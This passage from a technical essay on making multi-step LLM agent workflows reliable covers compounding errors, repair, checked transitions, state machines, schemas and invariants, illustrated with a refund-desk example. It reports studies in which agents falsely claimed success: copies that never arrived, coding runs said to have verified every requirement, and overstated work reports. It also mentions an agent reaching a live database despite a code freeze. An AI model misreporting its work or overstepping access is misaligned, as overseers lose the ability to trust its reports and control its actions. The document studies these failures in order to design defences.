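Repetition causes a different problem when each step works on the previous step's output. If the harness has the model revise its previous summary, any mistake in that summary becomes part of the input. This can happen even when every call succeeds and no outside service is involved. Retrying from the original text doesn't carry over the earlier mistakes.

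Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured the damage with pairs of edits that should cancel out. For example, they asked a model to split an organisation's accounts into a separate file for each type of expense, then merge the files back in order of date. A perfect model would restore the original. A run of ten such pairs makes 20 edits, each in a fresh session. The documents came from 52 fields, including recipes, subtitles, crystallography and computer code. For each field, a program compared the final version with the original, ignoring harmless changes such as writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g.

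All 19 models damaged the documents. A score of 100 means that the original came back intact:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The three best models lost about 25% on average. A short test can miss large differences between models. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost equal after two edits but 16 points apart after 20. When Laban and colleagues continued to 100 edits, GPT-5.4's score fell below 60 and was still declining.

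Most documents degraded through occasional large failures, not the slow wear that the averages suggest. About 80% of the total loss came from failures in which a single pair of edits lowered the score by at least 10 points. After 20 edits, 55% of GPT-5.4's runs and 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's had included such a failure. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while frontier models more often altered it, which is harder to notice because the document still looks complete.

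Longer documents degraded more. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on those of about 10,000. Removing unrelated files from the context raised its score on the standard documents from 71.5 to 77.8. Tools for reading files, writing them and running code did not help any of the four models tested, and GPT-5.4's score fell to 68.3 with them. The models often used these tools to rewrite whole files instead of changing only the relevant part. The harness was basic, so a better one might give different results.

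Python code was the main exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. Newer models also did much better than older ones. GPT-4o scored 14.7, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5. The newest models tested date from March 2026, so current ones may well lose less.

Repeated rewriting can also change how certain a text sounds without changing its facts. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. One report gave a lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, and the paraphrase gave it as the cause. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a statement more certain as to make it less certain. A Claude 4.5 model had made 20% of the medical sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In the scientific sentences, most of the change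 came with the first paraphrase.

Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged which version sounded more certain. People often disagree about this, but the model's judgements matched the average human opinion better than a typical individual's did. Asking the models to preserve the degree of certainty reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Removing the randomness with greedy decoding made it worse.

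*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports a similar build-up in chains of translations. Longer chains distorted the information more, and adding languages or models often made the distortion worse.

At the refund desk, a note that the customer "may have dropped the kettle" could become "dropped the kettle" after a few summaries, and the next step might deny the claim because of it. The harness can prevent this error by storing the customer's original message and giving it to every step that needs it, instead of passing along the latest summary. It can also have code copy the order number and the amount from the shop's records, so that no model has to rewrite them.

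## How errors build up over many steps

If each of the refund desk's four steps works 99% of the time, all four succeed in about 96% of runs. A workflow with a hundred steps has many more chances to go wrong, so even a step that looks excellent may not be reliable enough. How quickly the success rate falls as steps are added depends on how hard the steps are, whether errors occur together and whether anything repairs them.

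### The baseline

If a task has N steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^N. In an example from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), p is 99%, and the probability of success falls below one half at 69 steps.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen level s, which is ln s / ln p:

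| Success per step | Steps until success falls below 50% | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,932 | 99% |

An improvement from 99% to 99.9% hardly shows in a test of single steps, but it makes the workflow's reach ten times longer.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that all steps are equally difficult and that errors are never repaired. If some steps are harder than others, fewer runs succeed than the formula predicts from the average success rate per step. For example, if nine steps never fail and a tenth fails half the time, the average is 95%. The formula predicts that 60% of runs succeed, but only 50% do.

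When errors cluster in certain runs, more runs succeed than the baseline predicts. Suppose an agent fails 1% of steps on half of its tasks and 10% of steps on the other half. The average step succeeds 94.5% of the time, so the baseline predicts that the agent will complete 18% of 30-step tasks. The true figure is 39%, because the agent still completes most of the easier tasks.

The same effect complicates a debate about how failure rates change during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted agents' results on research-engineering tasks well. In the later *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concluded that the rate probably falls. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that comparing tasks of different lengths can't separate a change within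 a task from differences between tasks. In the example above, neither kind of task gets easier, but the failure rate among surviving runs falls from 5.5% at the first step to 1.5% at the 31st because the agent has by then failed nearly all the hard tasks.

### Tests with longer tasks

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, report that success rates fall faster with task length than the baseline predicts. They collected 23,392 runs by ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. To calculate the baseline, they treated a long task (30 minutes to two hours) as four short ones in a row. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the short tasks, so the baseline predicts 0.758⁴, or 33%, for the long ones, but the model succeeded on only 22%.

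The same calculation for other models gives a different picture:

| Model | Short tasks | Long tasks, predicted | Long tasks, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74% | 85% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81% | 79% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.7% | 30% | 63% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33% | 22% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8% | 12% |

On long tasks, eight of the ten models did better than the baseline. When medium tasks were treated as two short ones, six models did worse than the baseline. These results don't establish that success generally falls faster than p^N.

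Khanal and colleagues attribute the faster decline to agents that persist in an error once they have made it. But for a given error rate, clustering errors raises the success rate, because ten errors in one run spoil only that run instead of the ten they would spoil if each fell in a different run. A more likely explanation is that longer tasks also contain harder steps. The time a task takes a person is also a poor measure of how many steps it has. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for software tasks of the same length. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes treating a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess player's rating, and finds that this explains the data behind Ord's half-life about as well as the half-life does.

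A cleaner test adds more steps of the same kind. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) had agents follow a hidden chain, inspecting each node to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B reached the end of 87% of chains with eight links. If its failure rate per link had stayed constant, it would have completed 0.87², or 76%, of chains with 16 links, but it completed 13%. For DeepSeek-V3, the same calculation gives 45%, but it completed 27%.

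A curve with the baseline's shape fitted better than the alternatives in 28 of the 36 combinations of four task types and nine models. But in long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, so a good fit doesn't mean that the error rate is constant. The models were small or old, and the results are noisy. For instance, Qwen2.5-7B did better with 16 links than with four.

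### Errors that breed errors

The errors themselves can cause part of such a decline. Sinha and colleagues studied this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns numbers to many common words. At every turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

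To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, judging only whether the model added the new number correctly to whatever total it had. The models were less accurate when the history contained more errors. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more.

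When every earlier answer in the history was correct, models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100, so the length of the text was not their problem. But they made more mistakes when the history contained errors. Models trained to reason before answering did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing the history helped the other models, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

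The chance of a perfect run depends only on how accurate each step is after a correct history. Self-conditioning can't reduce that chance, because a perfect run contains no earlier errors to influence later steps. It does make recovery less likely after an error, and it distorts estimates of p that average over whole runs, since those averages include the steps that follow an error.

A later step can also fail just because it receives a wrong value. Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, separated this from a loss of ability. The models they tested passed a number through a series of tools and had to choose each tool by whether the current number was odd or even. In tasks with six steps, Llama 3.1 8B made 57% of calls correctly when given a correct history, but only 18% when it worked from its own history.

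That 18% comes from comparing each call with a fixed answer key. Once the model uses a wrong tool, it has a number from which it can't work out the values in the key, so every later call counts as wrong. In all 580 cases where another step followed a wrong one, that step was wrong too. Noorain and colleagues then counted a call as correct if it continued correctly from the number the model had. By this measure, an earlier error made a correct call about 15% less likely for Llama and 32% less likely for a second small model. Both estimates are imprecise, but most of the loss evidently came from passing on the wrong number.

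Earlier errors can also make a retry more likely to fail. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models an agent whose error rate per step is higher when a failed attempt remains in its context. Suppose the rate is 2% with a clean context and 5% after a failure. A 20-step attempt then succeeds 67% of the time with a clean context, but only 36% of the time as a retry in the same context. The harness can remove the failed attempt, but it has to keep the facts the model needs. In Mittal's tests, shortening the context made success rates fall faster, probably because the models lost earlier work they still needed.

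### Chains that hold up better than predicted

In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) found much slower decay. They built simulated online services and gave agents jobs such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading. Each job exists both as a separate task and as a segment of a chain of up to 20. They could therefore test independence directly by comparing a model's success rate on the chain with the product of its success rates on the separate segments.

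For two segments, the predicted and observed success rates were both about 84%. For 20 segments, the 19 models should have succeeded 41% of the time on average, but they succeeded 74%. Wan and colleagues made the prediction separately for each model and world, so a mixture of strong and weak models doesn't explain the gap. These figures leave out two worlds whose 20-segment chains no model ever passed. Including them lowers the observed rate to 61%.

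Some of the gap comes from the grading. A chain's grade depends only on the last segment and the earlier results that later segments need, so an agent can fail or skip some segments and still get credit for the chain. Successful runs of 20 segments typically used only 14 tool calls. Wan and colleagues don't say how much of the gap this explains, but a rough calculation shows that grading could explain all of it. A predicted success rate of 41% over 20 segments implies about 95.7% per segment. If only seven segments had to succeed and errors were independent, the success rate would be 0.957⁷, or about 74%.

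Wan and colleagues also suggest that success is correlated within a run, since a model that handles a world's early segments tends to handle the later ones. Their data can't separate this from the effect of the grading.

The failures were also concentrated in two of the nine worlds, which accounted for 169 of the 219 failed runs. Models passed about 92% of the runs in the other seven. In nearly all the failures in those two worlds, the agent left the service in the correct final state but returned a wrong or incomplete answer. The average error rate per segment describes such a workflow poorly. Its developers would gain most by fixing the final answer in those two worlds.

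### What repair is worth

The baseline's third assumption, that nothing repairs an error, is often false. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) corrupted models' weights and tracked the agents' behavior. Depending on the model, agents still completed 3.3% to 25.9% of the tasks in which they had made a malformed tool call. Some agents detected that the intended change had not happened and tried again, while others checked the call against the tool's required format and corrected it.

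Wang and colleagues describe how repair changes the odds with a model of three states. A run is clean if it contains no error, contaminated if it contains an error that someone could still repair, and failed if the damage is permanent. At every step:

- a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q;
- a contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r;
- a contaminated run fails with probability b.

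If c and x are the shares of clean and contaminated runs, the shares after one more step are

c′ = (1 − q)c + rx

x′ = qc + (1 − r − b)x

All other runs have failed. Wang and colleagues set q to 3% and b to 5% as an illustration, and varied r between 0 and 25%. Applying the equations 100 times gives the first, third and fourth rows below, and the other two show what happens if the error rate is only half as high:

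| Error rate q | Repair rate r | Clean after 100 steps | Contaminated | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 5% | 6% | 89% |
| 1.5% | 0% | 22% | 9% | 69% |
| 3% | 10% | 36% | 8% | 56% |
| 3% | 25% | 58% | 6% | 36% |
| 1.5% | 25% | 75% | 4% | 21% |

Halving the error rate from 3% to 1.5% raises the share of clean runs from 5% to 22%. Repairing a quarter of the contaminated runs at each step, with the error rate still at 3%, raises the share to 58%. Reaching 58% without repair would require cutting the error rate to about 0.54%.

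Repair has such a large effect because it can rescue a contaminated run before the run fails permanently. If b is the chance of permanent failure at each step and r is the chance of repair, a contaminated run fails before it is repaired with probability b/(b + r). Without repair, failure is eventually certain. With b at 5% and r at 25%, the probability is 0.05/0.30, or one in six, so an error rate of 3% causes about as many permanent failures as a rate of 0.5% would without repair.

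Agents without outside checks probably achieve a much lower r. If they eventually recovered from 25.9% of errors, the highest rate in the test with corrupted weights, r would be about 1.7% in this model, and 12% of runs would be clean after 100 steps. The comparison is rough because a malformed call is an unusually visible error. A harness can raise r by checking each step, or by running the step several times and taking a vote.

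Repair also has to come early. *MarkovSim* (2026), which describes a harness for building engineering simulations, reports on faults that passed the check on their own step and were found only later. The agent attempted eight repairs, and seven succeeded. In the eighth, two steps had used different units, and the agent noticed only when it extracted the results, after building nearly the whole model on the mistake. The attempted repair damaged the model and ended the run.

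Some errors leave almost no time for repair. If b is 75% instead of 5%, only 10% of runs are clean after 100 steps with a repair rate of 25%. At the refund desk, a wrong amount becomes hard to repair once the payment goes out, so a check on the amount has to run first.

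## How a checked step works and what it guarantees

In a checked step, the model produces a result, ordinary code tests it against explicit conditions, and the workflow continues only if the result meets them.

### One step, in order

In the refund desk's second step, a model applies the refund policy to order 4417. As a checked step, it runs like this:

1. **Load the saved state.** The harness reads the order number, the price paid, the customer's original message and any earlier refunds from a database, not from the model's conversation.
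2. **Test the precondition.** Code confirms that the step may start, for example that the extraction step has found a real order.
3. **Build the context.** The harness gives the model only what this decision needs.
4. **Generate.** The model returns a decision and an amount. Nothing outside the workflow changes yet.
5. **Check.** Code evaluates the transition criterion, the explicit condition for moving on.
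6. **Commit.** If the criterion holds, the harness saves the result. Before a payment, it also records that it is about to pay, and it sends the request with an idempotency key.
7. **Move on.** The harness looks up the next step in a fixed table and starts it.

If the check fails, the workflow's saved result does not change. The harness sends the failed condition back to the model and prompts it for another proposal, up to a fixed number of attempts. If the last attempt also fails, the harness passes the case to a person or stops without paying.

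Limiting a step's context can change its decision. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical workflow that sends patients to one of two care programmes. A patient qualifies for complex care if they have a high risk score or a recent acute hospital episode. If a model is given the whole file, the doctor's request for the other programme can influence its decision, or the model can misread "or" as "and". In the improved version, the step that decides on complex care receives only the risk score and the record of recent treatment, and code applies the "or".

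Sometimes a check can't run at all, which is different from rejecting the output. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the example of a file that a program can't parse. If the model wrote the file, it should get another attempt. If the file contains the check's own reference data, another attempt is pointless and the run should stop. The two failures look identical, so the developer has to list in advance which files the model may not write. Before Bhardwaj and colleagues adopted this rule, 24 of their checks ended the run over an empty or malformed file that the model could have fixed. At the refund desk, the workflow should retry if the model's output is malformed and stop if the order database is unreachable.

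The order of events at the commit matters too. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks an agent's tool calls against a formal policy and records each permitted call before running the tool. If the outcome remains unknown, the record stays, so an action that the policy allows only once remains blocked.

### Why code decides when a step is finished

In most agent frameworks, the model chooses the next action and decides when the task is done. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, object that this leaves control of looping, branching and stopping to a component that samples its answers. Their example is a report on eight web pages. A model running the loop may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early. A three-line loop in code visits all eight and calls the model only to summarise each page. Qi and colleagues accept that a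 model-run loop may work better for open-ended research without a known structure.

A model's report that it has finished is also poor evidence that it has. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) asked agents running on seven models to copy a file to another site of a live storage service, where it had to arrive within 30 seconds. The file did not arrive in time in 23 of 56 runs, and in 21 of those the agent reported success. Nearly all of these agents had checked something first. Six found nothing at the destination but reported success anyway, and five assumed the file had arrived because the service had accepted the transfer request. When the researchers told the agents the exact condition and deadline, missed deadlines fell from 23 to 8, but the agents still reported six of the eight as complete.

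Coding agents make similar claims. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), 35 of 45 failed runs ended with a final report, and in all 35 the agent claimed to have verified every requirement. Of the false claims in such reports that *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies, 235 (69.3%) overstated the success of the task. In one case, the agent said all changes were in place when some of the page's controls still had their old form.

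A model's output can also omit progress reports when the work is going well. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) tested a harness that relied on progress markers in the output. Missing markers ended 22.7% of the runs, usually before the work was complete, while premature claims of completion ended only 1.6%.

Some harnesses still accept the model's own report that its work is complete. Bhardwaj and colleagues point to one that the AI company DeepSeek released in August 2026. Its documentation describes completion as "worker self-declaration" and leaves an independent evaluator for later.

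The code must also check the right evidence. In a second task, Orzechowski and colleagues had agents delete a file from every site. A program that read the service's state once, when the agent reported success, accepted 9 of the 16 failed deletions. Their own check kept reading the state until the deadline. A transition criterion may therefore need to specify both when to check and what to check for.

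### The refund desk as a state machine

A finite state machine describes a process as a fixed set of states and the permitted moves between them. *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* (2025) writes it as M = (S, Σ, δ, s₀, F). S is the set of states, Σ the events and data that can arrive, s₀ the starting state and F the set of final states. The function δ gives the next state for each combination of state and input. A model's output is one such input, so the workflow can only move to a state the developer has listed, whatever the output contains.

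Writing the criteria is the harder part. A first draft for the extraction step might be "the request looks valid". Only a person or a model could apply that, and two of them might disagree. A testable replacement has four conditions:

- the order number matches an order in the shop's database;
- the sender's email address matches the one on the order;
- the shop's records show that the order arrived;
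- no refund exists for the same complaint.

Given the records, each condition has one answer. The list also shows what the vague wording had hidden: no record can show whether the kettle was cracked on arrival. That question remains a matter of judgement and belongs in the next step, where the shop can measure how often the model gets it right. The complete workflow looks like this:

| State | Work | Criterion for moving on | Next state | If the criterion fails |
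|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract | Model finds the order number and reason | All four conditions above hold | Decide | Two more attempts, then a person |
| Decide | Model applies the policy | The answer is "approve" or "deny". An approved amount is above zero and at most the price paid minus earlier refunds | Pay if approved, Notify if denied | Two more attempts, then a person |
| Pay | Code requests the saved amount | The payment service confirms that amount for this complaint | Notify | Up to five more requests with the same key, then a person |
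| Notify | Model drafts an email | The order number, decision and amount in the draft match the records | Send | Two more drafts, then a standard text |
| Send | Code sends the email | The mail server accepts it | Closed | A person |

The shop can add more routes, such as sending any refund above $200 to a person. The model's decision still selects between Pay and Notify, but the model can't skip the payment check or add a new state.

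reyn's *LLM as a constrained decision engine* documents a system that works this way. At each stage, the model receives a list of permitted next stages and the data that each requires. If it names a stage that isn't on the list or leaves out a required field, the system rejects the output and asks again, and after a set number of failures it aborts the run. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) applies the same principle to programming. A phase in which agents wrote files can't end until a security scan is clean, and after three automatic attempts at a fix, the case goes to a person.

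Some state machines use models, rather than code, to control transitions. In *SHERPA* (2025), a model may choose the next transition, and the condition guarding a transition may be a call to another model. Such a workflow is easier to follow than a single long prompt, but its transitions are only as dependable as those model calls.

Under the rules in *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026), a person's approval can't make a failed condition true. A manager who wants to give the owner of the $40 kettle $60 would have to change the rule or use a separate kind of action, such as a goodwill credit, with its own check. If the manager can override the cap, it holds only in runs without an override.

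Explicit states also help developers decide where to begin repairs. hamel.dev's *How do I evaluate complex multi-step workflows?* (2025) recommends a table that counts failed runs by the last state that succeeded and the first state that failed. If most failed runs succeed at Extract and then fail at Decide, the developer can start with the transition between them.

### Output that fits a schema

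Code can check a decision only if it can find the decision in the output. Developers therefore define a schema, which lists the output's fields and the values each may take. For the Decide step, the fields could be a decision ("approve", "deny" or "unsure"), an amount in cents and the policy clause number.

The harness can test the finished output against the schema and ask again if it doesn't fit, while constrained decoding prevents the error during generation. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) explains that a finite state machine can follow the text as the model generates it and keep it within a grammar, such as that of valid JSON. Before each token is chosen, the software sets the probability of every token that would break the grammar to zero, and the remaining tokens share the whole probability. If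 "maybe" has a logit of 3, "approve" 2 and "deny" 1, a schema that allows only "approve" and "deny" gives them 73% and 27% and makes "maybe" impossible, whereas an instruction in the prompt could only make it unlikely.

This guarantees the form of the output, but only if the grammar is correct and the output has enough room, since a length limit can cut the text off before the closing bracket. The constraint can also hide doubt, because a model that would have written "maybe" has to output one of the permitted words. The schema should therefore include "unsure", and the harness should send that answer to a person.

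A well-formed request may still break the rules. In tests on simulated customer service, Sankar and colleagues' system stopped 1,702 tool calls. Only 551, about a third, had the wrong form, such as an unknown tool or a missing field. Another 572 lacked authority, mostly because the customer had not confirmed the action or did not own the order or account. A schema can't check authority, because it depends on the shop's records and on what happened earlier in the conversation.

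### Rules that hold in every run

Suppose the shop wants to guarantee that the refunds on an order never exceed the price paid. Let p be the price and rₙ the total refunds after n transitions, including any the harness has recorded but the payment service has not yet confirmed. The rule is rₙ ≤ p, and the proof is by induction:

1. At the start there are no refunds, so r₀ = 0 and the rule holds.
2. Assume that the rule holds after n transitions. If the model proposes a refund of a, the harness commits it only if rₙ + a ≤ p. The new total is then rₙ + a, which is still at most p.
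3. If the check rejects the proposal, the total stays at rₙ. The other transitions don't change it either.
4. The rule therefore holds after n + 1 transitions, and so after any number of them.

The proof makes no assumptions about the model. If the shop has already refunded $30 of the $40 paid for the kettle, the harness rejects a proposed refund of $40,000 and one of $15 for the same reason: either would bring the total refunded above $40.

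The same argument works for any invariant, which is a rule that is true at the start and that every permitted transition preserves. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) proves the general case and treats rejected proposals the same way. Invariants can also concern the order of events. At the refund desk, for example, no payment goes out without a committed approval, and no email announces a refund before the payment service has confirmed it.

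The guarantee has two main conditions. The first is that the checks and the records they use are correct. Sankar and colleagues proved that their program permits a call only if the formal policy allows it, but the proof can't show that the formal policy matches what the company meant. A language model drafted their rules from the written policies and people corrected the drafts by hand, so an omission at that stage would go unnoticed. Even a simple check can have a gap. For example, an empty email would pass a check that the email contains no wrong amount.

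The other condition is that the state can change only through the harness. If the agent can also run arbitrary commands on a machine that stores the payment password, the cap in the refund tool doesn't guarantee that refunds stay under it. Replit's code freeze failed this way because the agent could still reach the live database.

Two runs at the same time can also break a rule that each obeys on its own. In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, Sterling (2026) describes two agents that share a budget of $100,000. One tries to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each amount fits the budget, so both go through, and together the agents overspend by $5,000. Sterling's remedy lets agents only propose actions, while a single component that can read the whole state tests the proposals and commits those that pass. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent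 LLM Coordination* says more generally that the check and the commit have to use the same version of the state, and that the harness must check again if the state changes in between. If two complaints about the kettle arrive together, the second check has to include the refund that the first has just reserved.

The proof does not show that the judgement inside a step is right. The refund desk would satisfy every criterion in its table even if the model denied every claim. Code could confirm some reasons for a denial, such as a missed deadline, but it cannot confirm that the customer dropped the kettle.

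### Why every run ends

The refund workflow never returns to an earlier state, and each state has a fixed limit on attempts. Extract, Decide and Notify allow three model calls each, so a run makes at most nine. Pay allows six requests. In general, if the graph of steps has no loops and each step v allows m_v attempts, the total number of attempts in a run is at most the sum of the m_v.

Sometimes a later step reveals an earlier mistake. The Decide step might find that the message concerns a different order, and the developer may want to send the case back to Extract with a fresh set of attempts. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that the run still ends if the whole workflow shares one limit on such returns. With at most R returns,

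total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × Σ m_v

Allowing a case to be sent back once raises the refund desk's limit from 9 model calls to 18. The operator can calculate this limit before the run starts and multiply it by the maximum cost of a call to find the most the calls could cost. The limit has to cover the whole workflow, because if each step had its own allowance and got it back whenever the case was sent back, two steps could pass the case back and forth forever.

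The proof assumes that each call ends, so the harness needs a time limit for every call. The proof also leaves out time spent waiting for a person, which the program cannot limit.

A run can end without achieving anything. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a loop that stopped on every run, as proved, but only after using up its attempts, because the agent program was returning empty output. As long as the harness keeps running, the refund desk can guarantee that each case reaches Closed or a person within a known number of calls, but it can't guarantee that the model will produce an acceptable decision.

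Rules about what must eventually happen are generally hard to enforce. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) checks agents' tool calls against rules about their order. Code can block a payment that comes before an approval, but it can't block a violation of "every customer eventually gets a reply", because at every point in the run the reply could still come later. Adding a deadline makes the rule testable. Code can then detect that 24 hours have passed without a reply and alert someone, but this doesn't guarantee that the customer gets one.

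### Generating and verifying as one action

*Managing the Stochastic* (Thompson, 2025) treats a model call and its check as a single action with three parts: a precondition, a generator and a guard. The guard returns pass or fail, along with feedback such as an error message. After a failure, the workflow stays in the same state, and the only change is that the model's context now includes the rejected attempt and the feedback.

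If every attempt has at least a probability ε of passing the guard, the probability that R attempts all fail is at most (1 − ε)ᴿ. With an ε of 70% and five attempts, a step fails at most 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, of the time, so a workflow with four such steps passes all of them in at least 99% of runs. The formula depends on ε being above zero for every input and after every failure. If the model misreads a particular complaint in the same way each time, more attempts won't help. An output can also pass the guard and still be wrong.

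Thompson tested the design with 13 small models, of 1.3 to 15 billion parameters, on three programming tasks. The guard ran the code against unit tests, and each model had 50 trials per task, with one attempt in the baseline and up to three retries in the guarded version:

| Model and task | One attempt | With guard and retries |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 15B, password validator | 0% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, cache | 48% | 98% |
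| Yi-Coder 9B, template engine | 56% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, template engine | 4% | 18% |
| Phi4-Mini 3.8B, cache | 60% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, all three tasks | 0% | 0% |

The guarded version took 1.2 to 2.1 times as much computation for models that could follow the instructions. Much of the gain probably comes from the extra attempts. Four independent attempts with a 56% chance each would produce at least one success 96% of the time, close to Yi-Coder's 98%. The feedback seems to have mattered more for StarCoder2, which never solved the password task in a single attempt. Because the same kind of test served as both the guard and the measure of success, the experiment provides little evidence about tasks where the guard can be wrong.

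### Workflows with and without enforced transitions

Orzechowski and colleagues repeated their file-copying task with a check that decided whether the task counted as complete. If the file had not arrived, the harness waited or sent the agent back to work, depending on the apparent cause. They ran 112 trials, half of them with an artificial delay that made the first deadline impossible to meet. The harness accepted 109 as complete, and later readings contradicted none of them. It reported the other three as unverified. For the two models with separate billing, the check added 5% to 17% to the cost of model calls.

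*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) also reports that enforcement kept agents within a policy. In eight runs, the software limited the number of iterations and protected certain files, and no phase broke the policy. In three runs of a similar loop with the rules only in the prompt, agents broke it. The comparison is limited because it includes only three prompt-only runs and the two loops used different software.

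Qi and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a success rate of 86.8% on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer through its screen, when code ran the loop and the model had at most 15 steps. The same model scored 72.1% on the public leaderboard with up to 100 steps. The leaderboard entry used a different harness, so we can't attribute the gap to the loop alone.

Sankar and colleagues measured what enforcement costs. They ran five Qwen models on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with 278 conversations per model for each version:

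| | No checks | Checks, bare refusal | Checks, with the reason for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that ran | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The zeros follow from the design, so they mainly confirm that the program works as intended. The completion rates are more informative. Refusing without an explanation lowered the completion rate by almost four points. The drop was smaller when the refusal included an explanation, and could be due to chance. Agents given the reason were more likely to meet the missing requirement and repeat the call successfully, but they did so for only 9.1% of blocked actions, compared with 5.5% when no reason was given.

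A stricter policy can reduce success on legitimate tasks far more. In a test of attacks through hidden or malicious instructions, the same system let agents read data but not change it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of them required changes. The system checked only tool calls, so an agent could still do harm through what it wrote to the user.

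A check's effect also depends on what happens after a violation. Elkoussy and Perez compared seven models on procedures of 2 to 50 tool calls. One version blocked a violating call with a warning but let it through if the model repeated it unchanged. This improved compliance for five of the seven models but does not guarantee it, because the model can repeat the call. Another version ended the run after three violations of the same rule. It gave the worst results for four models because they had no chance to recover. A safe stop protects the shop from a bad payment, but it leaves the case unfinished and someone has to take it over.

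The broadest comparison comes from Xu, Guo and colleagues. Their compiler, ARTIC, uses a model to turn a written procedure into steps with declared inputs and outputs, and ordinary code then chooses the route between the steps. They tested it on 488 cases from 11 fields, including order fulfilment and the classification of dangerous goods. The table shows the average share of cases solved:

| Model carrying out the work | Original text | Text rewritten by a model | Program written by a coding agent | ARTIC |
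|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 62% | 66% | 73% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46% | 46% | 73% | 82% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60% | 76% | 72% | 85% |

The gap was even wider across repeated runs. In the medical workflow, all ten attempts succeeded for 72% of cases with ARTIC and 16% with the original text. Compiling a procedure typically took under five minutes and cost less than $3 on average.

Moving the control flow into code was not enough alone. In the medical workflow, the coding agent's programs solved only 8% to 12% of cases, fewer than were solved using the original text. ARTIC also limits what each step receives, splits steps that combine several decisions, and tests the result against the original procedure on invented cases. When Xu, Guo and colleagues removed components like these one at a time, performance changed by 8 to 32 points.

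In warehouse inspection, ARTIC solved 50% of the cases with each of the three models, while Qwen3-235B solved 80% working from the original text. The identical scores suggest that the compiled procedure had lost or changed something, and code that enforces a mistaken procedure repeats the mistake in every run. Xu, Guo and colleagues attribute low scores in this field to the need for judgement, but Qwen3-235B evidently had enough judgement for most of the cases.

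## How much an imperfect check is worth

No exact rule determines whether a kettle was damaged, so any check on the refund decision will sometimes accept wrong decisions and reject correct ones. The check's value depends on how often it makes each mistake and how often the decisions are right before the check.

### What passes the check

Suppose a step succeeds with probability p, and its check has a false acceptance rate f and a false rejection rate r. The step produces a correct output that passes with probability p(1 − r), and a wrong output that passes with probability (1 − p)f. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is therefore

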